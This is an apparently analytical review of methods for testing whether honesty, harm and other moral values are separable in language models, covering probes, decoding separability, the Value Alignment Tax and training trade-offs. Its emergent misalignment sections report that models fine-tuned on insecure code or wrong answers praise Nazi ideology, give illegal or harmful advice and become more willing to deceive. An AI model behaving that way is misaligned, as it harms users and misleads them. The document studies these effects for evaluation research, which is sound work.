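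Silbert and Thomas object that we can straighten each participant's bounds separately instead of using a single transformation. The result fits equally well and has decisional separability for everyone, but the participants no longer share the same clouds. The method can therefore distinguish perception from decision only if the participants perceive the items alike, which 2 × 2 data can't establish. Silbert and Thomas also doubt that participants perceive the items alike, since studies of speech and faces have found large differences between people in the correlations. They prefer to assume decisional separability openly and interpret the rest of the results conditional on that assumption.

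Different language models have different training and activations, so there is little reason to expect shared clouds if each model is treated as a participant. It would be better to use one model and treat each instruction as a participant. In most language models, the computation for each word depends only on the text before it, so if the instruction comes after the story, the story's activations are the same under every instruction. This order comes close to guaranteeing shared clouds, although the model could still combine honesty and harm differently when it reaches the question. The instructions would also have to change how much weight harm gets, because the twin would be possible again if all the bounds tilted by the same amount.

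With any method, a comparison pair would make the result easier to interpret. Soto and colleagues advise running the same test on dimensions already known to be separable, because features of the task can by themselves cause dimensions to fail it. Morality and grammar would be a sensible pair for a recent language model, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 separated them well in *Value Entanglement*.

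### Gender and emotion in faces

People tend to associate anger with men and happiness with women. This might be because a stereotype affects their decisions, or because of the faces themselves, since lowered brows and thin lips suggest both anger and masculinity. Fitousi (2021), in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, tested the same set of faces with both Garner's tasks and GRT. The study shows what these methods add to research on social judgment and where they are still open to dispute.

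In the Garner tasks, 28 students sorted faces by emotion or by gender. Variation in the irrelevant dimension did not slow them significantly in either task, so by this test the two dimensions are separable. But when they judged emotion, they responded faster in blocks of angry men and happy women than in blocks of happy men and angry women.

Another 30 students did the identification task, completing 600 trials each. Each face appeared for 40 milliseconds between two masking patterns, which kept accuracy at 67.6%. Fitting GRT-wIND showed failures of perceptual independence, and of both perceptual and decisional separability for each dimension. Fitousi concludes that the stereotype involves both perception and decision, but does not claim that the shifts in criterion caused the stereotype, because the method gives no average bound for the group. Silbert and Thomas's objection applies here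 too. If the students did not all perceive the faces alike, the division between perception and decision is unsupported.

The correlations inside the clouds were +0.40 for angry men, +0.72 for happy women, −0.36 for happy men and −0.41 for angry women. Fitousi attributes this pattern to the stereotype acting within each type of face. But if faces that look more masculine also look angrier, all four clouds should tilt in the same direction. The alternating signs could instead arise because some glimpses were clearer than others. A clearer glimpse makes a happy man look more male and happier, and an angry man more male and angrier, so the correlation between looking male and looking angry would be negative for happy men and positive for angry men. A follow-up that replaced the happy faces with surprised ones gave +0.65 for angry men, +0.89 for surprised women, +0.20 for surprised men and −0.55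 for angry women, which could be a mixture of both effects.

The same thing could happen with a language model. If some paraphrases of Mara's story are plain and others vague, the plain ones will make both her honesty and the harm easier to identify. The clouds will then tilt in alternating directions even if the model never confuses honesty with harm. An evaluator who finds this pattern should check whether it persists among paraphrases that human raters consider equally clear.

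## Looking for separate moral dimensions in the model's activations

A model's answers often can't show whether harm changes the model's assessment of how dishonest a statement is or only how the model decides on an answer. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the activations it computes while producing an answer. They can measure honesty from these activations and check whether the measurement changes when only the harm in the story changes. Two studies from 2026 looked for separate moral dimensions in activations, but neither included honesty or ran this check. They mainly measured whether a model distinguishes one kind of moral content from another.

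### Probes, directions and angles

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a vector x, which contains 2,048 numbers in a small model such as OLMo-2 1B. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

reading = w · x + b

Researchers train the probe by adjusting w and b until the reading is positive for texts that contain a concept and negative for texts that don't. The weights w give the concept's *direction*, and b sets the cut-off. Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activations for one group of texts from those for another, as *Value Entanglement* did for morality, grammar and price.

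The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For directions of length 1,

cos θ = w₁ · w₂

The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

Two dimensions are not necessarily separable when their directions are at right angles, because a change in one can still shift the reading for the other. In an invented example, the activations contain only two numbers, the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the harm direction is (0, 1). If a more harmful outcome adds (0.5, 2) to the activations, the harm reading rises by 2, but the honesty reading also rises by 0.5.

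Two probes can also point in similar directions even though a change in harm moves only the harm reading. Suppose the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the harm direction is (0.71, 0.71), so their cosine is 0.71. If a more harmful outcome adds (0, 2) to the activations, the harm reading rises by about 1.4 and the honesty reading stays the same. Whether the two readings change together depends on how the activations move when harm changes, which the angle between the probes doesn't measure.

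Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, so a cosine near zero between two probes could mean that they have picked up mostly noise.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that angles also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If someone doubled the first number in every activation and halved the weight that later layers give it, the model's output would not change. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. A probe's readings don't have this problem, because halving the probe's first weight restores them exactly.

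### Encoding and decoding separability

Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*, extended general recognition theory from behaviour to brain activity. Let r be the responses of the neurons that encode a dimension A, here honesty, and let B be harm. *Encoding separability* of honesty from harm means that these responses have the same distribution at both levels of harm:

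p(r | AᵢB₁) = p(r | AᵢB₂), for every r and i

A decoder turns the responses into a single estimate, Â. The most common kind is linear, Â = β + b · r, which has the same form as a probe. *Decoding separability* means that the estimates have the same distribution at both levels of harm:

p(Â | AᵢB₁) = p(Â | AᵢB₂), for every Â and i

If encoding separability holds, a decoder receives the same distribution of responses at both levels of harm, so its estimates must also have the same distribution at both levels. Therefore, if decoding separability fails, encoding separability must fail too.

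The reverse inference is invalid. If harm shifts the average responses by a vector δ, it shifts the average estimate by b · δ, which is zero whenever b is at right angles to δ. Infinitely many decoders meet this condition, and each would miss the shift. Perceptual separability is decoding separability for the particular decoder the brain uses.

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which part of a layer encodes honesty, so we can't test that part alone for encoding separability. The layer as a whole will fail the test if it encodes harm at all, because its activations will differ between low-harm and high-harm stories. It is therefore more useful to test whether decoding separability holds, ideally for the decoder that the model uses to produce its answer.

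Neuroscientists often use a weaker test, in which they train a classifier at one level of the irrelevant dimension, try it at another, and conclude that the representation is invariant if accuracy stays above chance. This test would miss the shift in the opening example of the previous section, where harm raised every impression of dishonesty by 0.5 but accuracy with a fixed cut-off only fell from 77% to about 75%. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, warn that such tests are also prone to false positives because brain imaging measures neural activity indirectly. Researchers can record a language model's activations directly, but that would not help the test detect the shift in the example.

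Soto and colleagues also tried their method on people in a brain scanner, who identified two men's faces with neutral or sad expressions. The planned analysis found no significant failures of decoding separability. An exploratory analysis found a region where identity was less separable from emotion than emotion was from identity, which matched an asymmetry in earlier behavioural data. The angle test found no departures from right angles anywhere. Across the brain, the angle results explained at most 1.35% of the variation in the separability results, so the two tests were almost unrelated in practice.

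### Six moral directions in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson studied three models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which activates only some of its parameters for each word. None of them was trained as an assistant. The six probes cover care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the pairs from handwritten examples, and each probe was trained on 32 of its 40 pairs.

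The study distinguishes three patterns. In *collapse*, all six directions are nearly the same, so the model represents only that a text is about morality. In *isolation*, the directions are at right angles and share no component. In *integration*, they differ but share a component. The average cosine of 0.26 in OLMo-2 1B fits integration. Pairs at the same layer ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The average stayed between 0.19 and 0.29 across the layers of all three models.

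The matched non-moral probes, whose average cosine was only 0.013, covered sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

A second measure, the number of effective dimensions, adds little. It counts the independent components needed to account for 90% of the variation among the six directions. The count was five at every layer, but five is the maximum for six directions because the calculation first subtracts their average. Six random directions would also give five, and so did the model before any training. The result rules out collapse but can't distinguish integration from isolation, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

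Each probe has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 sentences. Accuracy was nearly perfect, but each test had only 16 sentences, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Retraining the probes on random resamples of the pairs gave directions whose cosine similarity with the originals averaged about 0.8 in the later layers and somewhat less in the early ones.

Using new texts changed the directions much more. The study built a second set of directions for OLMo-2 7B from published vignettes that psychologists had tested on people. For each foundation, the original and new directions had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. With the same method, directions for different foundations within the original sentences had a higher average cosine, 0.41. The vignette set had only five items per foundation, which must account for some of this. Still, a probe trained on one set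 of items may not measure the same thing on another.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that six moral foundations form two groups: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities. The study found no sign of this grouping, but its test could not have produced a significant result. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is .10. The observed p-values for OLMo-2 1B ranged from .40 to .80.

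Care and sanctity were grouped together most consistently, which Reblitz-Richardson suggests may reflect a common concern with protection. But in all three layers with a full set of published cosines, the two were less similar to each other than the average pair. They may instead be grouped together because neither has much in common with the other four.

The study also trained probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the agony, which sets care against authority. If a dilemma were simply the sum of its parts, its direction would lie in the plane formed by its two foundation directions. The study measured the share that did:

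S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

S averaged 0.118 at each dilemma's best layer, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by unrelated foundations. The dilemma directions therefore overlap somewhat with their component foundations, but on average about 88% of each direction lies outside the plane those foundations form.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as a representation of the moral conflict itself. Writing style is at least as plausible an explanation, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the foundation sentences are plain statements. The dilemma directions formed a separate cluster from the foundation directions, but the separation disappeared once Reblitz-Richardson kept only the parts along the moral directions, which supports the writing-style explanation.

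### Fourteen models and the case for pluralism

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B, each before and after training as an assistant. They used GPT-5 mini to help write 1,325 one-sentence vignettes covering five foundations (all of the above except liberty) and, as a control, breaches of ordinary social norms. Each foundation's direction is the average activation for its vignettes minus the average for the comparison vignettes.

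Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions work on ordinary language by applying them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured the difference between the readings for these posts and those for a comparison group, in standard deviations. In the seven models without assistant training, the difference ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. They conclude that models learn from text alone to distinguish the foundations, and that later training adjusts these distinctions but doesn't create them.

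The distinctions are real but weak. For authority, the most distinct foundation, a labelled post had a higher reading than a comparison post 61% of the time in the median model, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures overstate the separation because they come from the layer where it was largest.

The study also tested whether the directions affect behaviour, by adding a multiple of each one to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

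x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength, which could be positive or negative. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching questionnaire score rose almost linearly with α. Yu and colleagues searched every layer for one that responded this way, which makes success more likely. They then repeated the test in four models using combinations of ten narrower features that aligned with each direction, and the effect was larger in 17 of 20 cases.

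These results show that the directions can influence moral answers, but not that each direction influences only its own foundation, because the results of the main test include only the matching score. The care direction would still pass if adding it raised all five scores equally. The missing figures would complete a five-by-five table of each direction's effect on each score.

Yu and colleagues argue that their findings support pluralism over the dyadic account. They say that models separate moral content into several irreducible dimensions instead of placing it on a single scale of harm. This argument has three problems.

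Their own comparisons between foundations show fewer than five clear dimensions. The distance between loyalty and authority was at most 0.27 in all 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it was 0.07, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Overall, the foundations were closer to three groups: care, sanctity, and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

Differences in topic could also produce separate directions. Vignettes about authority tend to mention bosses and rules, so a model could distinguish them from vignettes about bodily contamination without representing what makes either wrong. Some of the narrower features seem to track topics. One that the study assigns to authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one assigned to fairness responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence.

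The dyadic account accepts that people can tell disloyalty from impurity, but holds that both seem wrong because both seem harmful. Testing this would require measuring how harmful the model judges each act to be and checking whether that explains its judgments of wrongness. The study lists the unclear relation between its results and the dyadic account among its limitations.

### What the moral directions have in common

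The shared component in the OLMo models may reflect emotional charge rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be more emotionally charged than neutral ones, so a direction for emotional charge would appear in all six probes. The non-moral comparison set included sentiment, but only as one concept among six, so it could not reveal a component that many emotional concepts share. Comparing emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral versions would settle this. Reblitz-Richardson identifies this experiment but did not run it.

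It is possible to work out how strong the emotional component would have to be. Suppose each moral direction has a cosine of c with a direction for emotional charge. After researchers remove the emotional part from all six, the average cosine of 0.26 becomes approximately

(0.26 − c²) / (1 − c²)

This is zero when c is about 0.51. If the moral directions had cosines of around 0.5 with emotional charge, nothing specifically moral would be left to explain.

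Yu and colleagues scored the sentiment of their vignettes from the words used. The loyalty vignettes scored slightly more positive than the social-norm control and the authority vignettes slightly more negative, so a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant is unlikely to explain all the directions. But a sentence can be upsetting without negative words, so emotional intensity remains a possible explanation.

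A shared component can also come from the comparison texts. Suppose six groups of sentences have average activations m₁ to m₆, a neutral group has average n, and these seven vectors have the same length and are all at right angles to each other. The direction for each group i is mᵢ − n. Any two of these directions have an inner product of ‖n‖², and each has a squared length of 2‖n‖², so their cosine is 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same n, because the six group averages are at right angles.

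Reblitz-Richardson found almost exactly this. When six non-moral probes shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine similarity was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. The main moral probes avoid this problem because each has its own matched neutral sentences. The steering experiments by Yu and colleagues still have it, because they compare all five foundations with the same social-norm vignettes. Adding any of the five directions therefore also pushes the model away from whatever is specific to those vignettes.

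### From directions to judgments

Even if a model had completely separate directions for two moral dimensions, its scores on them might not be separable. The model in the previous section that labeled a statement deceptive if x + 0.25y > 0.75 could have directions for x and y at right angles, but its honesty score would still depend on harm.

Overlap doesn't necessarily cause a problem either. If an early layer's honesty reading partly reflects harm, a later layer that also receives a harm reading can subtract harm's contribution.

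### Comparing readings across levels of harm

A more direct test would check for decoding separability in factorial items from many scenarios like Mara's. A probe for honesty, trained on other scenarios, would give a reading for each version of a scenario. If honesty is separable from harm for this probe, the level of harm should not change the distribution of readings for either honest or deceptive statements.

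Because each scenario appears at both levels, the simplest measure is the average change in the reading when only the harm changes. An average can miss a change in spread, so Soto and colleagues base their measure on the area between the two distributions:

L1 = ∫ |p(Â | AᵢB₁) − p(Â | AᵢB₂)| dÂ

L1 is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.5 apart, it is about 0.39. Random variation alone will make L1 greater than zero, so the evaluator should repeatedly swap the "low" and "high" labels at random within scenarios, recalculate L1 each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the original value. The evaluator should then run the same test on a probe for harm, comparing honest and deceptive versions, since the effect may run in only one direction.

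The nearest existing result concerns writing style. Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes, trained on plain statements, to the narrative dilemmas. The moral text still scored higher than its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. But the readings as a whole had shifted, so the old cut-offs no longer worked, and the probes for authority and loyalty classified texts at close to chance. The directions transferred well, but the moral readings were not separable from style by the standard of decoding separability. Harm could shift honesty readings in the same way, and a test that only ranked honest statements against deceptive ones would not detect the shift.

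The evaluator should either describe the outcome before Mara's statement or take the reading after the end of the story. In most language models, a reading taken at her statement can't reflect an outcome that comes later. The reading would be identical at both levels of harm, so honesty and harm would appear perfectly separable whatever the model did. Averaging over every word, as Reblitz-Richardson did, causes the opposite problem, because the words that describe the harm then contribute directly to the honesty reading.

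The result also depends on the probe's training stories. If they include all four versions equally often, training favours weights that ignore harm, and with 2,048 numbers to weight, it will often find them. Such a probe could pass the test even if the model's own judgment of honesty depends on harm. If the training stories are all low-harm, the probe may respond to harm by accident, so it could fail even if the model's own judgment of honesty doesn't depend on harm. It therefore makes sense to train both probes. If even the balanced probe fails on new scenarios, honesty and harm are hard to separate at that layer. If only the low-harm probe fails, honesty can be measured separately from harm, but the model may not use that separate signal.

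Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the tenant's job or the colour of the building, will probably move the honesty readings slightly, because almost any change to a text moves the activations. Such changes can serve as a control. Harm should count as interfering with the honesty readings only if changing it moves them more than irrelevant changes of similar length do.

The evaluator could also take readings at two points, after the story and after the question about Mara's honesty. If the same probe works at both points but harm affects its readings only after the question, that would suggest that the model represents honesty separately and mixes in harm when it prepares its answer.

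These readings can't fully resolve the ambiguity from the previous section, where x and x′ = x + 0.25y explained the same answers equally well. If linear probes can read x and y from a layer, adding 0.25 times the y probe's weights to the x probe's weights gives a probe that reads x′. Finding x or x′ in the activations shows that the model could use it, but to learn which one it does use, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the answers change.

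## Changing one value and measuring what happens to the others

An evaluator can test whether two values are linked in a model by changing one and measuring both. The evaluator can change a value by putting examples of it in the prompt, by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further on a small set of texts), or by steering the model (adding a direction to its activations). If the two values are separable, changing one should leave the score on the other the same.

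Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little, so the evaluator needs a control, such as fine-tuning on texts of similar length and style that have nothing to do with either value. In this invented example, each figure is the change in a score out of 100:

| Fine-tuning | Change in honesty | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| On neutral texts | −3 | −2 |
| Towards honesty | +12 | +6 |
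| Towards harmlessness | −2 | +9 |

Compared with the neutral texts, training towards honesty raised honesty by 15 points and harmlessness by 8. Training towards harmlessness raised harmlessness by 11 points and honesty by only 1. Without this control, the evaluator would have concluded that training towards harmlessness slightly lowered honesty.

### The Value Alignment Tax

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) ran this kind of test on the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones, such as conformity and tradition, side by side and conflicting ones, such as conformity and stimulation, on opposite sides. Each value covers several narrower ones, 56 in all. "Helpful" and "honest" both belong to benevolence, so the main scores for the ten values can't show whether those two are separable.

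GPT-4o-mini wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, it then wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a father is making breakfast. He expresses hedonism by pouring plenty of maple syrup on the pancakes, and suppresses it by ignoring his craving for coffee and concentrating on making his children happy. The second action also expresses care for others, so examples like it could raise a model's benevolence score even if the model keeps hedonism and benevolence separate.

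The model under test rates each action from 1 to 5 in relation to a narrow value. Chen and Shen convert a rating r to (r − 3)/2, which runs from −1 to 1, and reverse the sign if the action violates the value. Averaging over the narrow values gives a score E for each broad value v in each sample s. The shift caused by an intervention is

δₛ(v) = Eₛ(v) after − Eₛ(v) before

The average shift in the targeted value is the *gain*. The tax measures whether different values shift in the same samples. Let R(u, w) be the rank correlation between the shifts in values u and w. The value-level tax on u is

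VAT(u) = √(Σ R(u, w)²), summed over the other values w

and the system-level tax for n values is

nVAT = √(Σ VAT(u)² / n)

The published formulas also include each value's correlation with itself. That correlation is always 1, so under them nVAT could never be less than 1. The published results lie between 0.09 and 0.16, so the calculation must have left out these self-correlations.

Suppose there are only three values, and shifts in security correlate at 0.3 with shifts in conformity and −0.4 with shifts in hedonism, while shifts in conformity and hedonism are uncorrelated. The tax is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 for security, 0.3 for conformity and 0.4 for hedonism, so nVAT = √((0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16)/3) = 0.41. Because the formula squares the correlations, a negative correlation adds as much to the tax as a positive one of the same size.

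Chen and Shen gave four models prompts containing two, four or eight example decisions. The examples either reinforced security or suppressed power, hedonism or stimulation. These are some of the results with eight examples:

| Model | Gain, hedonism | nVAT, hedonism | Gain, security | nVAT, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
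| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Chen and Shen conclude that interventions with similar gains can have different side effects. They also find that conformity, tradition and security often have the highest taxes. Because these three values are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, Chen and Shen argue that the pattern reflects the structure of human values. However, they report that strong correlations often link values far apart on the circle, which fits that argument less well.

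### How much of the tax could be noise

The tax hardly depends on how much the intervention changed the target value. Hedonism moved about 14 times as far in Gemini as in GPT-4o-mini, yet nVAT was the same. Fine-tuning Qwen on stimulation gave a similar result. Training it to imitate example answers produced an average gain of 0.253 and training it on pairs of better and worse answers produced 0.081, but the taxes were 0.110 and 0.111. If changing the target value also changed the others, we would expect larger changes in it to move them further.

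The correlations behind these figures are also small. With ten values, an nVAT of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.04. (It would be 0.13 if the calculation divided by n instead of √n, which would fit one of the paper's charts better.) The test set covers about 80 scenes. If each sample is a scene, unrelated shifts would typically have a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, so chance could account for the whole tax. If each sample is instead one of the 9,002 test actions, chance correlations would be nearer 0.01, and the tax would be small but probably real. Running the test twice with no intervention would show whether chance explains the tax, but Chen and Shen do not report doing this.

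The tax can also miss a side effect that is the same in every scene. If an intervention lowered benevolence by exactly 0.2 each time, the change would not vary, so it could not correlate with anything. Chen and Shen define a more direct measure, the average shift in an untargeted value divided by the size of the gain, but do not include it in their results tables. In the invented example above, it would be 8/15 = 0.53 for the effect of honesty training on harmlessness, after subtracting the control.

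One of Chen and Shen's examples shows what a real side effect might look like. In a scene at a free health fair, a model first described guiding families to services and watching their children. After prompts that suppressed power, it described waiting quietly and letting the families manage alone, which was also less helpful. Chen and Shen chose examples with large changes, so this one can't show how often such side effects happen.

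### Emergent misalignment

Teaching a model something narrow and harmful can have much larger side effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology and give illegal advice in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The fine-tuned models also became more willing to deceive. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

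Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters more than the code. This difference may depend on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

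Secretly flawed code is both harmful and deceptive, and the educational version removes the deception and much of the harm together. These experiments therefore can't show whether training the model to cause harm made it less honest or training it to deceive made it more harmful.

Training on wrong answers to trivia questions comes closer to varying honesty alone, because a false trivia answer rarely hurts anyone. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 such answers. They asked the models 320 questions designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the most harmful of ten replies to each question from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71. Training on insecure code raised it only to 0.39, but those models often replied with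 irrelevant code, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Vaugrante and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage by training the models on correct answers to the same questions. Harmfulness fell to 0.18 in the full-sized GPT-4.1, but the average for the three sizes was still 0.43. On a questionnaire where the models chose between good and bad intentions in hypothetical situations, the average score for bad intentions fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.09. An evaluator who relied only on the questionnaire would have thought the models had almost recovered.

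The effect also spread unevenly. After training on insecure code, the full-sized model rated itself 0.66 on a scale from good to evil but only 0.33 on a scale from honest to dishonest. These are self-ratings, so the model's behavior may have changed in different proportions.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If one internal direction controlled all kinds of bad behaviour, any harmful training might push a model along it and lower every score at once. Earlier research supported this idea by finding that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice had very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends heavily on the format of the training data:

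| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

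In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.28%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction for misalignment in general.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words, in separately misaligned models. Three heads recurred across the models, and their activations could partly substitute for one another.

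### Were the values close together beforehand?

Emergent misalignment might spread because a model's representations of different values overlap before the harmful training begins. *Value Entanglement* offers a reason for this overlap. People use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, so a model that learns from their writing may represent these kinds of goodness in similar ways. Training that lowers one kind would then lower the others.

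The results of fine-tuning on unpopular tastes fit this hypothesis. The examples include a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is neither harmful nor dishonest, yet the resulting misalignment direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one for bad medical advice. The model may represent bad taste and bad morals in overlapping ways. But the similarity disappeared when the same tastes were expressed as code, so some of it must come from the conversational format.

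Nadaf found a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model was given identical text after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The directions in which its activations differed were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour to generalize. The directions also describe a speaker's character, and a reckless speaker could be both harmful and dishonest even if the model represents harm and honesty separately.

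Other studies show that a model's activations before training help to predict where misalignment will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses these activations to predict alignment scores on individual questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. They found that closer prompts produced worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated this from groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer, so the relation for single prompts is probably weaker. The distance between prompts also depends on topic and format, not only on values.

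One comparison counts against the hypothesis that overlapping values cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found less emergent misalignment in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If overlap were the main cause, GPT-3.5's values should overlap relatively little. But *Value Entanglement* found that GPT-3.5's grammar ratings followed morality closely, while those of newer OpenAI models hardly did. This isn't decisive, because harm and honesty may overlap differently from morality and grammar.

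Measuring the overlap and the spread in the same models would give better evidence. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could measure how much the level of harm shifts each model's honesty readings, then train all the models on the same harmful but honest texts. If the hypothesis is right, honesty will decline most in the models with the largest initial shifts. The hypothesis would gain stronger support if reducing the overlap also reduced the spread while the model still learned the narrow lesson. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, although the broad solution is more stable and efficient.

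### Does good behaviour have a common cause?

If bad behaviours spread together, perhaps good ones do too, and developers could improve many values by training one. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls this minor good news but raises two objections. First, the model may have learned something that only correlates with goodness, which might, for instance, put too much weight on social consensus. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't reliably guide what it does, since light training can make the same model profess either virtue or vice.

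The page is mainly about superintelligent AI, but its objections also apply to ordinary evaluation. Suppose a model has learned to sound cautious, which raises both its honesty and harmlessness scores on most tests. The scores will correlate until a test includes a case where caution is misleading, such as a doctor giving a vague answer about a serious diagnosis. A good harmlessness score therefore can't replace a test of honesty.

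### Training helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers usually want all three values at once. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, include results from an earlier method, H³Fusion, on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The rows appear to show the model before training and after training for each value:

| Trained for | Helpfulness (win rate) | Unsafe answers | Honesty (truthful × informative) |
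|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 13.79% | 42.00% | 18.82% |
| Helpfulness | 66.52% | 46.00% | 26.89% |
| Harmlessness | 59.86% | 33.00% | 32.03% |
| Honesty | 6.80% | 3.20% | 41.10% |

Every kind of training changed all three scores. Training for honesty halved helpfulness and almost eliminated unsafe answers, but shorter answers could explain both changes without a strong link between the values. The honesty data consist of questions with short factual answers, and a model that learns to reply in one sentence will seldom beat a fuller answer or give detailed harmful instructions. Similarly, training for harmlessness may have raised helpfulness by 46 points because the base model had little training in answering questions.

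Kashyap, Dras and Naseem developed a system that trains a separate component for each value and combines their outputs. They refined it in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026), where they argue that the three goals interfere with each other when developers train them in isolation. Their main comparison is between a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and the base-model figures above. With fine-tuning, helpfulness rose from 13.79% to 37.45% and honesty from 18.82% to 39.60%, while unsafe answers fell only from 42.00% to 40.20%.

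Some results show that a score may have little to do with the value it is named after. In the 2025 study, the LLaMA version trained for harmlessness scored 80.17% for honesty, while the version trained for honesty scored 63.01%. The harmlessness data contained 27,186 question-answer pairs and the honesty data only 5,678, so the amount of training data may have mattered more than its content.

### Other reasons why scores move together

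A change in several scores does not by itself show that a model's judgments are integral, because the training texts may combine the values. Secretly insecure code, for example, is both harmful and deceptive. An evaluator could separate harm from deception by writing factorial training sets, including one of harmful truths and one of harmless lies, and measuring how each affects both scores. A neutral set written in the same style would control for tone and length. A test of general ability would show whether the model has simply become worse at everything.

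Training may also change what a model does without changing how it judges. A model that has learned to lie and give dangerous advice might still judge that Mara deceived her tenant, whatever happened to him afterwards. The evaluator should therefore repeat the factorial ratings after training. If harm affects the honesty ratings no more than it did before, the training changed the model's conduct on both values but left its judgments as separable as before.

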